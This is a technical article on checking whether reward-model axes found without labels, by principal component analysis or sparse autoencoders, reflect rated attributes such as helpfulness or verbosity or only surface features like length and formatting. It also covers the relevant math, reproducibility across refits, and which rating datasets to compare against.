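# Testing whether reward axes found without labels track rated attributes or surface features

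## What a discovered reward axis is and what a check must show

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its makers train it so that the score predicts which of two responses a person would choose, then use it to train chatbots toward responses that score well. Most reward models return a single score, but researchers have recently tried splitting it into several reward axes, each scoring a response on something different. Some of their methods find the axes without any information about what they mean, so the axes have numbers instead of names. Axis 9 might track humour, caution about dangerous requests, or just the number of words, and someone has to find out which before relying on it.

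### From choices to a score

The data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response someone preferred. Developers collect comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 such comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, who marked each one on a six-step scale and added a sentence or two of explanation. Training usually discards most of that detail. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the textbook's companion course that almost everyone reduces each comparison to one chosen and one rejected response.

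The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and P(A ≻ B) is the chance that a person prefers A to B. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. These rewards can therefore rank responses to the same prompt but can't be meaningfully compared across prompts, as Wang, Dong and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* (2024).

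The reward comes from an embedding, the list of numbers into which a language model converts a prompt and response. The list has 2,048 numbers for the model Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, the two examples that Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, give. Write φ for the embedding. The last layer of the reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products, so r = w·φ. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

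$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot z\big), \qquad z = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$$

and z is the difference vector. It holds all the information that the last layer gets about how the two responses differ, while w holds what training has extracted from people's choices. The two lists are equally long, so w is a direction in the space of difference vectors, and the further z points along w, the more confidently the model predicts that A wins. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this Bradley-Terry regression, to mark it off from the 1952 method of estimating scores directly for the items under comparison. Because the regression works from embeddings, it can score a response that nobody has ever compared with anything.

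### One pair, several explanations

Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response is a single plain sentence that says to blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse with cold water. The other is 200 words under a heading, with numbered steps, bold type and a warning that hot water sets the stain. The annotator picks the longer response. They may have found the warning useful, or they may like long answers or numbered steps, and the recorded choice is consistent with all of these explanations.

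A toy version shows the difficulty in numbers. Let the embedding have only three numbers, standing for useful advice, length and layout (no real embedding is so obliging), and let the long response minus the short one give z = (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). A reward that counts only advice, with weights (2, 0, 0), gives w·z = 1 and predicts the long response with 73% confidence. So does a reward that counts only length, with weights (0, 1, 0), and so does one that counts only layout, with weights (0, 0, 1.25). It takes other pairs to tell the three apart:

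| What the reward counts | Long, formatted, better advice vs short, plain | Short, plain, better advice vs long, formatted | Long, plain vs short, formatted, equal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.5, −1.0, −0.8) | (0, 1.0, −0.8) |
| Advice only | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Length only | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Layout only | 73% | 27% | 27% |

*Predicted chance that the first-named response wins.*

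Real datasets contain pairs of the second and third kind only as often as the response generators happen to produce them. Length and formatting in particular tend to occur together. For example, one feature that *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares across five datasets combines length with headings, lists and other formatting.

People use background knowledge to judge why someone made a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry model has no such knowledge built in, so it treats both differences as equally plausible causes.

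### Why several axes, and why without labels

Lambert writes that a single reward compresses many things into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste. Luo and colleagues object that a single score tends to reflect the majority's preferences and works badly when qualities conflict.

There is some direct evidence that people need separate weights. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare responses in 21 cases where language models had disagreed. The raters agreed with one another 92.8% of the time about which response had more of a given quality, such as detail or clarity, but only 57.6% of the time about which was better. The sample was small and hand-picked, but language models acting as judges showed the same gap on a much larger one. When two of them chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%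 of the comparisons of single qualities. If people mostly see the same things in a response and weigh them differently, a set of axes with personal weights should fit their preferences better than one score.

The obvious way to get such axes is to have people rate each response on named qualities. A quality rated this way, whether by people or by a model, is an annotated attribute. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotators, on average 3.41 per sample, to get ratings for 21,362 responses, and they and their vendor discarded roughly half of all the annotations. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, used an existing collection of 550,000 preference pairs. Ratings also cover only the qualities that somebody thought of beforehand, which Movva and colleagues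 give as a reason to have an algorithm look for the features instead.

Language models can write the ratings far more cheaply, but their ratings are biased. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that GPT-4, the annotator behind several widely used datasets, favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), verbosity ratings from model judges had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for ratings from people. An axis that only counted words would therefore look like a much better verbosity axis when checked against model ratings than against human ones.

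### What the algorithms return

A discovered axis is a direction in the space of difference vectors that an algorithm found without any attribute labels. One way to find such axes is principal component analysis (PCA). It first finds the direction along which the difference vectors spread out most. Each later direction is the one with the greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many directions as the embedding has dimensions. PCA chooses directions only by spread, and a wide spread need not mean a strong preference.

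Luo and colleagues turn each of these directions into a separate reward and number them from head_0 upwards. PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction means "more", because a direction and its exact opposite solve the problem equally well. To see what the heads had captured, the team scored the first 100 on benchmarks with named categories. On the Gemma-2B reward model, head_9 had the best score for humour and tied for the best score for user-friendliness. These scores aren't enough to name the axis, since an axis for a light, chatty tone could plausibly do well at both. The team acknowledges as a limitation that it did not examine each of the thousands of heads by hand.

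A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a list of features and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. The version that Movva and colleagues train on difference vectors has 32 features. It computes how strongly each feature is present in a pair, sets all but the strongest to zero, which leaves about four per pair on average, and adds up the remaining features' directions to approximate the original vector. The network is trained to make this approximation close, without using information about which response won. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model's internal states, with far more features than the state has numbers, and then trains a reward on the features using ordinary preference pairs. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the SAE in such designs learns its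 features separately from the reward, so the features may not matter to anyone's choice.

An SAE's features come with numbers and no names, as PCA's directions do. A person or a language model supplies the name afterwards, by reading pairs in which the feature is strong. (The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues runs the other way. A language model first writes out reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into named dimensions, and only then does the method fit a direction to each name. Those directions are not discovered axes in the sense used here.)

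How well the axes predict preferences doesn't show what they represent, so measuring accuracy can't replace naming them. Luo and colleagues fitted weights on their 100 PCA axes to just five examples of each of five kinds of preference, and accuracy on the Gemma-2B model rose from 0.714 with a single score to 0.900. But 100 random directions, fitted in the same way, reached 0.848, nearly three quarters of the gain. On the larger Llama model, random directions of the same type did slightly worse than the single score, 0.823 against 0.844, while the PCA axes reached 0.931, so the PCA axes do contain something that random ones lack. Wang, Mu and colleagues observe that work on learned preference components rarely examines what the components represent.

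### Three questions about an axis

Whether an axis measures a nameable property depends only on the responses, not on which one won. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the ways in which the two responses in a dataset's pairs consistently differ. If both responses are always equally formal, no axis can pick up formality, whatever people think of it. A property can also vary a good deal and have little effect on which response wins. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, 12% of pairs differed in whether a response made its answer depend on the user's circumstances, but this changed the predicted chance of winning by only one percentage point.

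Testing whether people's choices depend on the property is a separate step that requires a record of which response won. Movva and colleagues call the properties that predict the winner "expressed preferences". On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' responses, headings, lists and bold type raised the predicted chance of winning by 19 points with length held fixed. A result from one dataset may not hold in another. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose response tended to win in the Nectar dataset but lose in PPE Best-of-K. These results are also correlations. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features cause the choices, and holding length fixed rules out only one alternative explanation.

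A regression also cannot show whether a reward should depend on the property. Annotators in Community Alignment disfavoured, by 34 points, responses that stressed environmental sustainability. Three quarters of these annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The property has a clear name and the annotators' choices follow it closely, but a reward model that learned it could penalise sustainability on prompts where it matters.

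A surface feature is a property of form that can change while the content stays the same. A program can usually count it. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the markers for bold type. Word count is a surface feature, whereas verbosity is an attribute that someone must judge, and the human correlation of 0.44 shows how much the two can differ. A nuisance variable is a feature that predicts choices or drives an axis but is not what the reward is meant to capture. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the problem as preference learning that rewards attributes that predict the labels without tracking quality. Sustainability in Community Alignment is a nuisance variable but not a surface feature. Length is a surface feature but sometimes a legitimate preference, since suppressing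 it everywhere can remove informative content, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes.

The first step in checking a discovered axis is to measure how closely it follows held-out ratings, which are attribute ratings that were not used to find or choose the axes. The second is to give the axis a written name and test that name on fresh pairs. The third is to test whether length, formatting or another surface feature accounts for the axis's scores. The last is to decide whether the reward should keep the axis.

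## Why the largest axes need not be preferences

PCA numbers its axes by spread, so the first few need not be the things people care about most. Sun and van der Schaar's survey says that the first axis "aligns with the majority preference". The survey is describing the method of Luo and colleagues, whose derivation seems to justify this reading but has the wrong sign on one constant. When the sign is corrected, a wide spread counts against an axis.

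### Building a Decomposed Reward Model

Luo and colleagues call their method Decomposed Reward Models. It takes its embeddings from a fixed language model or reward model and writes every difference vector z as chosen minus rejected. A covariance matrix then summarises the N vectors:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

For Gemma-2B, the covariance matrix of the difference vectors has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Each entry on the diagonal is the variance of one coordinate, and each entry off the diagonal measures how two coordinates vary together.

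PCA finds the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions w that C only stretches or shrinks, so Cw = ℓw. If w has length 1, the eigenvalue ℓ is the variance of the difference vectors along w. Each eigenvector becomes a reward head by replacing the trained weights in the last layer. The team uses both w and −w, so 50 directions give 100 heads. To fit a new user, the team computes each head's average loss L on a few of the user's choices, then adds up the heads with weights proportional to exp(−L).

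Choices therefore affect the last step, where they set the weights, and can also affect the first if the embedding comes from a reward model. They have very little effect on the step in between, where PCA picks the axes.

### The sign of a constant

A difference vector and its reverse give the same matrix when multiplied by their own transposes:

$$(-z)(-z)^\top = zz^\top$$

Let M be the average of zzᵀ over all pairs, without subtracting the mean. M is the same whether the analyst writes every pair as chosen minus rejected, as rejected minus chosen, or in random order. PCA on M can't use the preference labels because M doesn't contain them.

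Subtracting the mean changes this a little, because C = M − μμᵀ and μ depends on the order. If people tend to choose the more helpful response, μ points towards helpfulness in chosen-minus-rejected data. Centring removes that shift, so which response was chosen can affect C only by lowering the variance along directions in which chosen responses consistently differ from rejected ones. Luo and colleagues assume a mean of zero in their derivation, but their experiments use scikit-learn's default PCA, which subtracts the mean.

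To argue for a link with preference learning, they subtract a penalty λ|w|² on large weights from the Bradley-Terry objective and look for the w at which the slope is zero. For small rewards, they replace 1 − σ(t) with ½ + ct for some constant c and arrive at Cw = (2λ/c)w, which has the form of the eigenvector equation. They describe the relationship as approximate, not as an equivalence. But they never work out c, and the argument depends on its sign.

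The expansion of the log-sigmoid and its slope is

$$\log\sigma(t) \approx -\log 2 + \frac{t}{2} - \frac{t^2}{8}, \qquad 1-\sigma(t) \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{4}$$

so c = −¼, and the equation becomes Cw = −8λw. Variances can't be negative, so no covariance matrix has a negative eigenvalue, and the only solution is w = 0. The objective itself leads to the same place. When the difference vectors have mean zero, the term t/2 averages out and leaves

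$$J(w) \approx -\log 2 - \frac{1}{8}\,w^\top C w - \lambda |w|^2$$

Both terms that contain w are penalties, so the best reward is w = 0, which gives every response the same score. This also holds without the approximation, because the log-sigmoid is concave and spreading w·z around a mean of zero can only lower the average log-sigmoid. The paper also has a version of the objective in which w must have length 1. In that version, to the same order of approximation, the best direction is the one with the smallest variance, which PCA lists last.

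Leaving the mean in brings preferences back. Setting the slope to zero now gives

$$w \approx 2\,(M + 8\lambda I)^{-1}\mu$$

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of M on which the difference vectors have mean μₖ and mean square mₖ, the weight is 2μₖ/(mₖ + 8λ). The numerator measures how far winners sit from losers on average, and the spread is in the denominator. A wide axis gets a large weight only if winners and losers are correspondingly far apart on it.

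In the experiments, head_0 had the highest overall accuracy of any head on both benchmarks and with both reward models. Luo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that PCA approximates preference learning, but the embeddings came from reward models, whose earlier training could also explain the result. That training had already taught the models to separate preferred responses from rejected ones along one direction of the last layer, and it could easily have stretched the embeddings until they varied most along that direction. PCA would then be recovering a preference that supervised training had put there. The team also tried an ordinary instruction-tuned model, Gemma-2-9B, but the results it gives are for weighted combinations of heads fitted to labelled examples, so they don't show whether that model's largest axis is a preference. Even on the Gemma-2B reward model, only the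 weights for ordinary chat were concentrated on the first few heads. The weights for safety were spread much more evenly over all 100.

### A worked example

Suppose responses differ only in length and helpfulness, which vary independently. The differences between paired responses are normally distributed around zero, with variance 4 for length and 1 for helpfulness. Raters always choose the more helpful response, regardless of length.

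| How the analyst writes the pairs | Length | Helpfulness | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Chosen minus rejected, mean left in | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Chosen minus rejected, mean subtracted | 4 | 0.36 | 92% |

*Variances; in the second row, mean squares around zero.*

In the last row, each difference is chosen minus rejected, so the helpfulness difference is always positive. Its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and its mean square is still 1, so its variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The length difference keeps its variance of 4 because the chosen response is as likely to be shorter as longer.

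PCA puts length first in all three rows, though a reward that counted only length would predict these raters' choices no better than chance. The formula for w gives length a weight of zero because the mean difference in length is zero. With noisier raters, the mean difference in helpfulness is smaller, and the variance of helpfulness after centring lies between 0.36, the value for perfectly consistent raters, and 1.

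The ranking also depends on how the embedding scales each attribute. If the embedding tripled the scale of helpfulness, the variance of helpfulness would rise to 9 and it would become the first axis, even though the responses and choices stayed the same.

### Training a sparse autoencoder on differences

An SAE drops PCA's requirement that axes stand at right angles, but it too learns without seeing who won. Movva and colleagues start from a general-purpose text embedding of each response and feed the difference vectors to a network with two layers:

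$$a = \text{BatchTopK}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat z = W_d\,a + b_d$$

The first layer computes the 32 activations, and the second uses those that BatchTopK keeps to compute ẑ, a reconstruction of z. BatchTopK ranks activations across a batch of pairs and keeps an average of four per pair, so one pair can use six features and another two. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between z and ẑ. After training, a learned cutoff replaces the ranking.

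Most SAEs set negative activations to zero. When the input is the difference between two responses, a zero for emojis could mean that neither response has any or that response B has more. Movva and colleagues found that such networks learn two features for one property, one for each direction. They let activations be negative, so that a positive value means response A has more of the feature and a negative value means B does. They also add the reconstruction error from the first eight features alone to the error from all 32, which encourages a mixture of broad and narrow features.

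Before training, the team swaps the two responses at random, so their order holds no information about the winner. The training data also includes ties. The network learns the features that most reduce the reconstruction error, which favours features with wide spread, much as PCA does. In the example above, a network with one feature would leave an average squared error of 1 if the feature were length and 4 if it were helpfulness.

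In practice, the features that vary and the features that people care about overlap a good deal. On average, a regression on the 32 activations improved on guessing by 67% as much as a fine-tuned reward model did, and by 84% as much as the full embeddings allowed. The training does not guarantee this overlap, and it holds for the features as a set, not for each one.

### How sampling decides which axes can appear

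The distinction that Movva and colleagues draw between measurable and expressed preferences follows from how a preference dataset comes about. They write the probability of one record, with prompt p, responses A and B, and recorded choice y, as a product:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(A,B\mid p)\cdot\Pr(y\mid A,B,p)$$

The first two factors cover which prompts people write and which responses the models generate. Together they determine the difference vectors, up to sign, and therefore the measurable preferences. Only in the third factor does a person choose between the responses, and the expressed preferences are estimated from those choices with a separate regression of the winner on each feature.

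How common a feature is poorly predicts how much it affects preferences. On LMArena, 45% of pairs differed in formatting and only 16% in whether a response refused the request, yet refusing lowered the predicted chance of winning by 31 points, a larger effect than formatting had. In the HH-RLHF dataset, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question appeared in 24% of pairs and raised the predicted chance of winning by 7 points, while going along with a violent or illegal request appeared in only 9% and lowered it by 14.

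Two datasets show how far the second factor alone can change the axes. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 language models at a high temperature, which makes output more random. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to write four responses with diverse values. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found features that concern style, tone and, above all, whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the features concern content, such as environmental issues, social justice, or practical steps as opposed to advice about mindset.

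The team thinks the sampling is the likely cause, and it is hard to see what else would produce this pattern. Different models have different policies on refusal, so pooling 21 of them creates pairs in which one response is a refusal and the other isn't. If an axis-finding algorithm run on PRISM suggested that people's values vary mainly in their attitude to refusals, that result would largely reflect differences between the models.

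### Axes that rotate

Some axes depend on little more than which pairs happened to be sampled. Suppose humour and formality vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Every direction in the plane they span then also has a variance of 1, so small chance differences in the sample determine whether PCA returns the humour axis or an equal mixture of the two. PCA may return humour and formality when run on one half of the data, and two mixtures at 45 degrees to them when run on the other.

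Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, work out how far apart two neighbouring eigenvalues must be before their axes deserve separate interpretation. Let δ be the gap between them as a fraction of the larger one. Under a normal distribution with n independent samples, a standard criterion for choosing between statistical models treats the two as equal when

$$\frac{\delta}{2} < 1 - n^{2/n} + n^{1/n}\sqrt{n^{2/n}-1}$$

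For 1,000 samples, the threshold is 21%. All but one of the classic datasets tested had at least one pair of eigenvalues below it, and sometimes that pair was among the largest eigenvalues.

Preference datasets are bigger, which lowers the threshold. The formula gives about 8% for 10,000 pairs and 1.4% for the 550,000 of Luo and colleagues. But embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and their eigenvalues get closer together further down. If the k-th eigenvalue were proportional to 1/k, the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues would fall below the threshold from about the 12th axis with 10,000 pairs and from about the 72nd with 550,000. The real thresholds are higher, because pairs that share a prompt are not independent. The length axis in the worked example does not have this problem, because the gap between the eigenvalues 4 and 1 is 75%.

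Szwagier and Pennec recommend interpreting the whole subspace that a group of near-equal axes spans, or rotating the axes within it until they are easier to interpret. In some reward methods, the individual axes are arbitrary however large the sample is. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give each user their own weights on a few shared reward directions. The predictions depend only on the product of directions and weights, so an analyst can mix the directions in any invertible way and undo the mixing in the weights. The analyst could therefore give a single direction any cosine with "helpfulness" without changing any prediction. For this reason, the team interprets only the combined directions, which mixing leaves unchanged.

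### What the impossibility theorem covers

The best-known result on whether unlabelled data can reveal its own underlying factors comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that if several independent factors generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to scramble those factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the data keep exactly the same distribution. An algorithm that sees only the data can't tell the original factors from the scrambled ones without some further assumption, which the team calls an inductive bias.

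They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

This means that no algorithm can establish from difference vectors alone that its reward axes are the real ways in which responses differ. PCA assumes that the axes are at right angles and ranks them by variance, and an SAE assumes that each pair differs in only a few respects. The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it doesn't show that either assumption is wrong. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the true factors.

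Even unique axes need not be meaningful. PCA's axes are unique, apart from sign, whenever the eigenvalues differ. If longer responses in the worked example tend to be more helpful, with a correlation of 0.5, the first axis becomes 0.96 × length + 0.29 × helpfulness, and the second 0.96 × helpfulness − 0.29 × length. Every large sample will give these two axes, but neither is a quality anyone would think of rating.

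Sparsity can provide a stronger guarantee. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the spark condition, under which two different combinations of at most k features never produce the same vector. The features are unique, apart from order and scale, if this condition holds, the data are varied enough and the reconstruction is perfect. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs meet such conditions. The spark condition is easy to meet with only 32 features in a much larger embedding, because it holds if no feature's direction is a combination of the others. But the reconstruction won't be perfect, because four features can't capture everything that distinguishes two responses.

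### Refitting before naming

Theory doesn't settle whether a given axis is reproducible, so an analyst has to refit and check whether the axis reappears. This should happen before naming it, because an axis that doesn't reappear can still get a convincing name. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words.

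To run the check, the analyst divides the prompts at random into two halves and fits the axes to each half separately. Dividing by prompt keeps the same response from appearing in both halves. For an SAE, the analyst also refits several times on the same data with new seeds. Standard PCA doesn't need this step because it returns the same axes every time. Varying the seed alone isn't enough, because Eldagla and colleagues found that the reward direction shared by all their users had an average cosine of 0.9999 across ten seeds but only 0.86 across five splits of the data.

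The axes from two fits then have to be paired up, since their order may differ. Song and colleagues use the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{matchings}}\sum_{(i,j)}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{|a_i|\,|b_j|}$$

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are axes from the two fits, n is the number of matched pairs, and the absolute value allows for a reversed sign. The average can hide a few axes that have no close match in the other fit, so the individual cosines matter more for naming. For a group of axes with nearly equal eigenvalues, the analyst should compare subspaces. One way is to sum the squared cosines between all k axes of one group and all k of the other, then divide by k. Each cosine between the humour and formality axes above and their 45-degree mixtures is 0.71 in absolute value, but the subspace score is 1, the maximum.

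Researchers often call two features the same when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so a match this close is unlikely to be chance. But 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the features could still have different meanings. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a pair a little below the cutoff, with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6. The feature in one network responded to medical words, and its partner in the other responded to mathematical expressions and code.

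Published results show that large SAEs often share few features. Paulo and Belrose found that two networks with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them, and two with about 33,000, trained on a smaller language model, shared 42%. Low reconstruction error doesn't mean that the features match. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens (word fragments). With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of features matched. With 50 million, 29% did. These were BatchTopK networks, the type that Movva and colleagues use. Smaller networks tend to agree more, so one with 32 features may do much better, but testing that requires a refit, because these figures come from networks hundreds of times larger.

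A feature that fails the test isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same data and counted how many runs each feature appeared in. Most appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. But the unstable features of different runs lay in much the same subspace. Each run divided it differently, as PCA does when eigenvalues are nearly equal. The unstable features were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions and 11% of those of stable features.

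Stability does not reliably screen out surface features in preference data. Those unstable features were rare patterns of spelling and punctuation, whereas response length varies in almost every pair and should come back in every refit. An error in the data can be just as stable. While testing LoRe, an earlier method with shared reward directions, Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so the embedding model received every rejected response in brackets and quotation marks. All the learned directions converged on this difference, and accuracy on held-out pairs was about 0.98. It fell to about 0.59 when the team formatted both sides alike. Changing the split or seed would not have exposed the error, because the brackets were in every part of the data.

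## Choosing the attribute ratings to compare against

An analyst needs outside information about the responses to name an axis that survives refitting. Ratings of single responses are the most useful, because the analyst can subtract one response's rating from the other's and compare the differences with the axis's scores over many pairs. For example, if response A scores 3 for verbosity and response B scores 1, the pair's verbosity difference is 2. Other datasets label only the pair as a whole, and those labels are harder to interpret.

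### Datasets that rate each response

Nvidia's HelpSteer project is the main source of human ratings. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had annotators score 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on the five attributes that HelpSteer2 later reused. Of these, correctness means that a response has all the relevant facts and no errors. Coherence is consistency and clarity, complexity is the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity is the amount of detail.

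HelpSteer2 is a better choice than the original HelpSteer for studying differences between responses. HelpSteer has four responses per prompt, which makes six possible pairs, but the responses all came from one model and only one annotator scored each. HelpSteer2 has one pair per prompt, but the two responses always come from different sources and at least three annotators scored each one. Wang and colleagues also had annotators score the two responses one after the other, so that the gap between the scores would be better calibrated.

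HelpSteer3 has no numerical attribute ratings, but a companion set, HelpSteer3-Feedback, has up to three written comments on each response. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned these comments into yes/no labels. A language model listed the qualities each annotator mentioned, quoted the supporting words and recorded whether the response had each one. The team kept a label only if every other annotator of that response had mentioned something similar, which cut 1.2 million labels to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 labels against the comments, and their majority verdict agreed with 88.9% of the labels.

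These labels cover 1,414 qualities, far more than HelpSteer2's five, but only where annotators chose to comment. After filtering, each comment yields 1.27 labels on average. A response with no label for repetition may still be repetitive, so the labels can show that an axis follows clarity but not that it ignores repetition.

UltraFeedback contains GPT-4 ratings of qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. The HelpSteer team found such ratings hard to trust, especially when nobody had checked them against human judgment. They are also a poor test for a verbosity axis, because model ratings of verbosity follow length so closely.

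Testing a safety axis requires data that contains unsafe responses, which Wang and colleagues filtered out of HelpSteer3. PKU-SafeRLHF grades the harm in each response from 0 (none) to 3 (severe, such as large-scale casualties or economic losses).

### Pairs labelled by category

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four main categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The score for an axis is the share of pairs in which it ranks the chosen response higher. Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) tests preferences that depend on context. Luo and colleagues used five of its categories, including humour and scientific rigour, with a little over 80 pairs in each.

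The category gives the general subject of the comparison, but the two responses may also differ in other ways. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the chosen response puts its answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after a heading that reads "Answer". An axis that detected only the box would rank these pairs correctly. GPT-4 also labelled the better response for some of the hard chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Wang and colleagues give three reasons to stop using RewardBench for the strongest reward models: these two problems and the fact that the best models now score above 95%.

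The RLBFF team's PrincipleBench comes closer to testing one attribute at a time. It uses annotations that the HelpSteer3 project collected but did not release. Annotators answered seven yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it repeated itself, contained incorrect information or left out key information. The team kept 487 pairs, an average of about 70 per question, in which all three annotators agreed and one response passed while the other failed. The response that passed may also be longer or better formatted.

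### MRMBench

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns two of the rated datasets into MRMBench, a benchmark with six tasks. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from the original HelpSteer. An easy version merges the grades into two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version merges them into three.

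For each task, the team froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the embedding of a single response. They then measured accuracy on about 1,000 other responses. In the main results, the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average accuracy on both the easy version (79.6%) and the hard one (67.0%). The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct baseline reached 75.2% and 62.0%. No model ranked high on all six tasks.

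The team also trained ten reward models, used each to train a chatbot, and compared the chatbots' win rates with the reward models' accuracy on the hard version. The correlation was above 0.8 for every attribute. For overall win rates it was 0.89, compared with 0.34 when accuracy was measured on RewardBench. But the ten models differed mainly in how much preference data they had, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and more data would tend to improve both accuracy and win rates.

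Skewed classes make some of the accuracies hard to interpret. In the easy complexity task, 87% of the training examples are "basic", so a classifier could ignore the response and still do well. Five of the 16 models in the main results, ranging from 2 to 8 billion parameters, scored exactly 90.9% on this task, most likely because their classifiers labeled every test response "basic". The harmlessness classes are nearly even, and accuracies range from 54.5% to 90.9%, so these scores do distinguish between models.

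MRMBench tests the whole embedding. Its classifier can use whichever direction works best, so a high score doesn't mean that any discovered axis points in that direction. For naming axes, the benchmark is mainly useful as a standard of comparison, because a direction fitted to its verbosity labels shows roughly how well any single direction could track verbosity. Analysts should compare correlations instead of accuracies, because a classifier's scores can track complexity quite well and still fall on the "basic" side of the cutoff for every response.

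### What "held out" requires

The rated responses must not share prompts with the pairs used to fit the axes. Datasets with different names can still overlap, because many draw on the same sources. Over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. HelpSteer3 also used ShareGPT, but only for code and multilingual prompts, which HelpSteer2 had excluded. Its other prompts came from a different collection, to avoid overlap.

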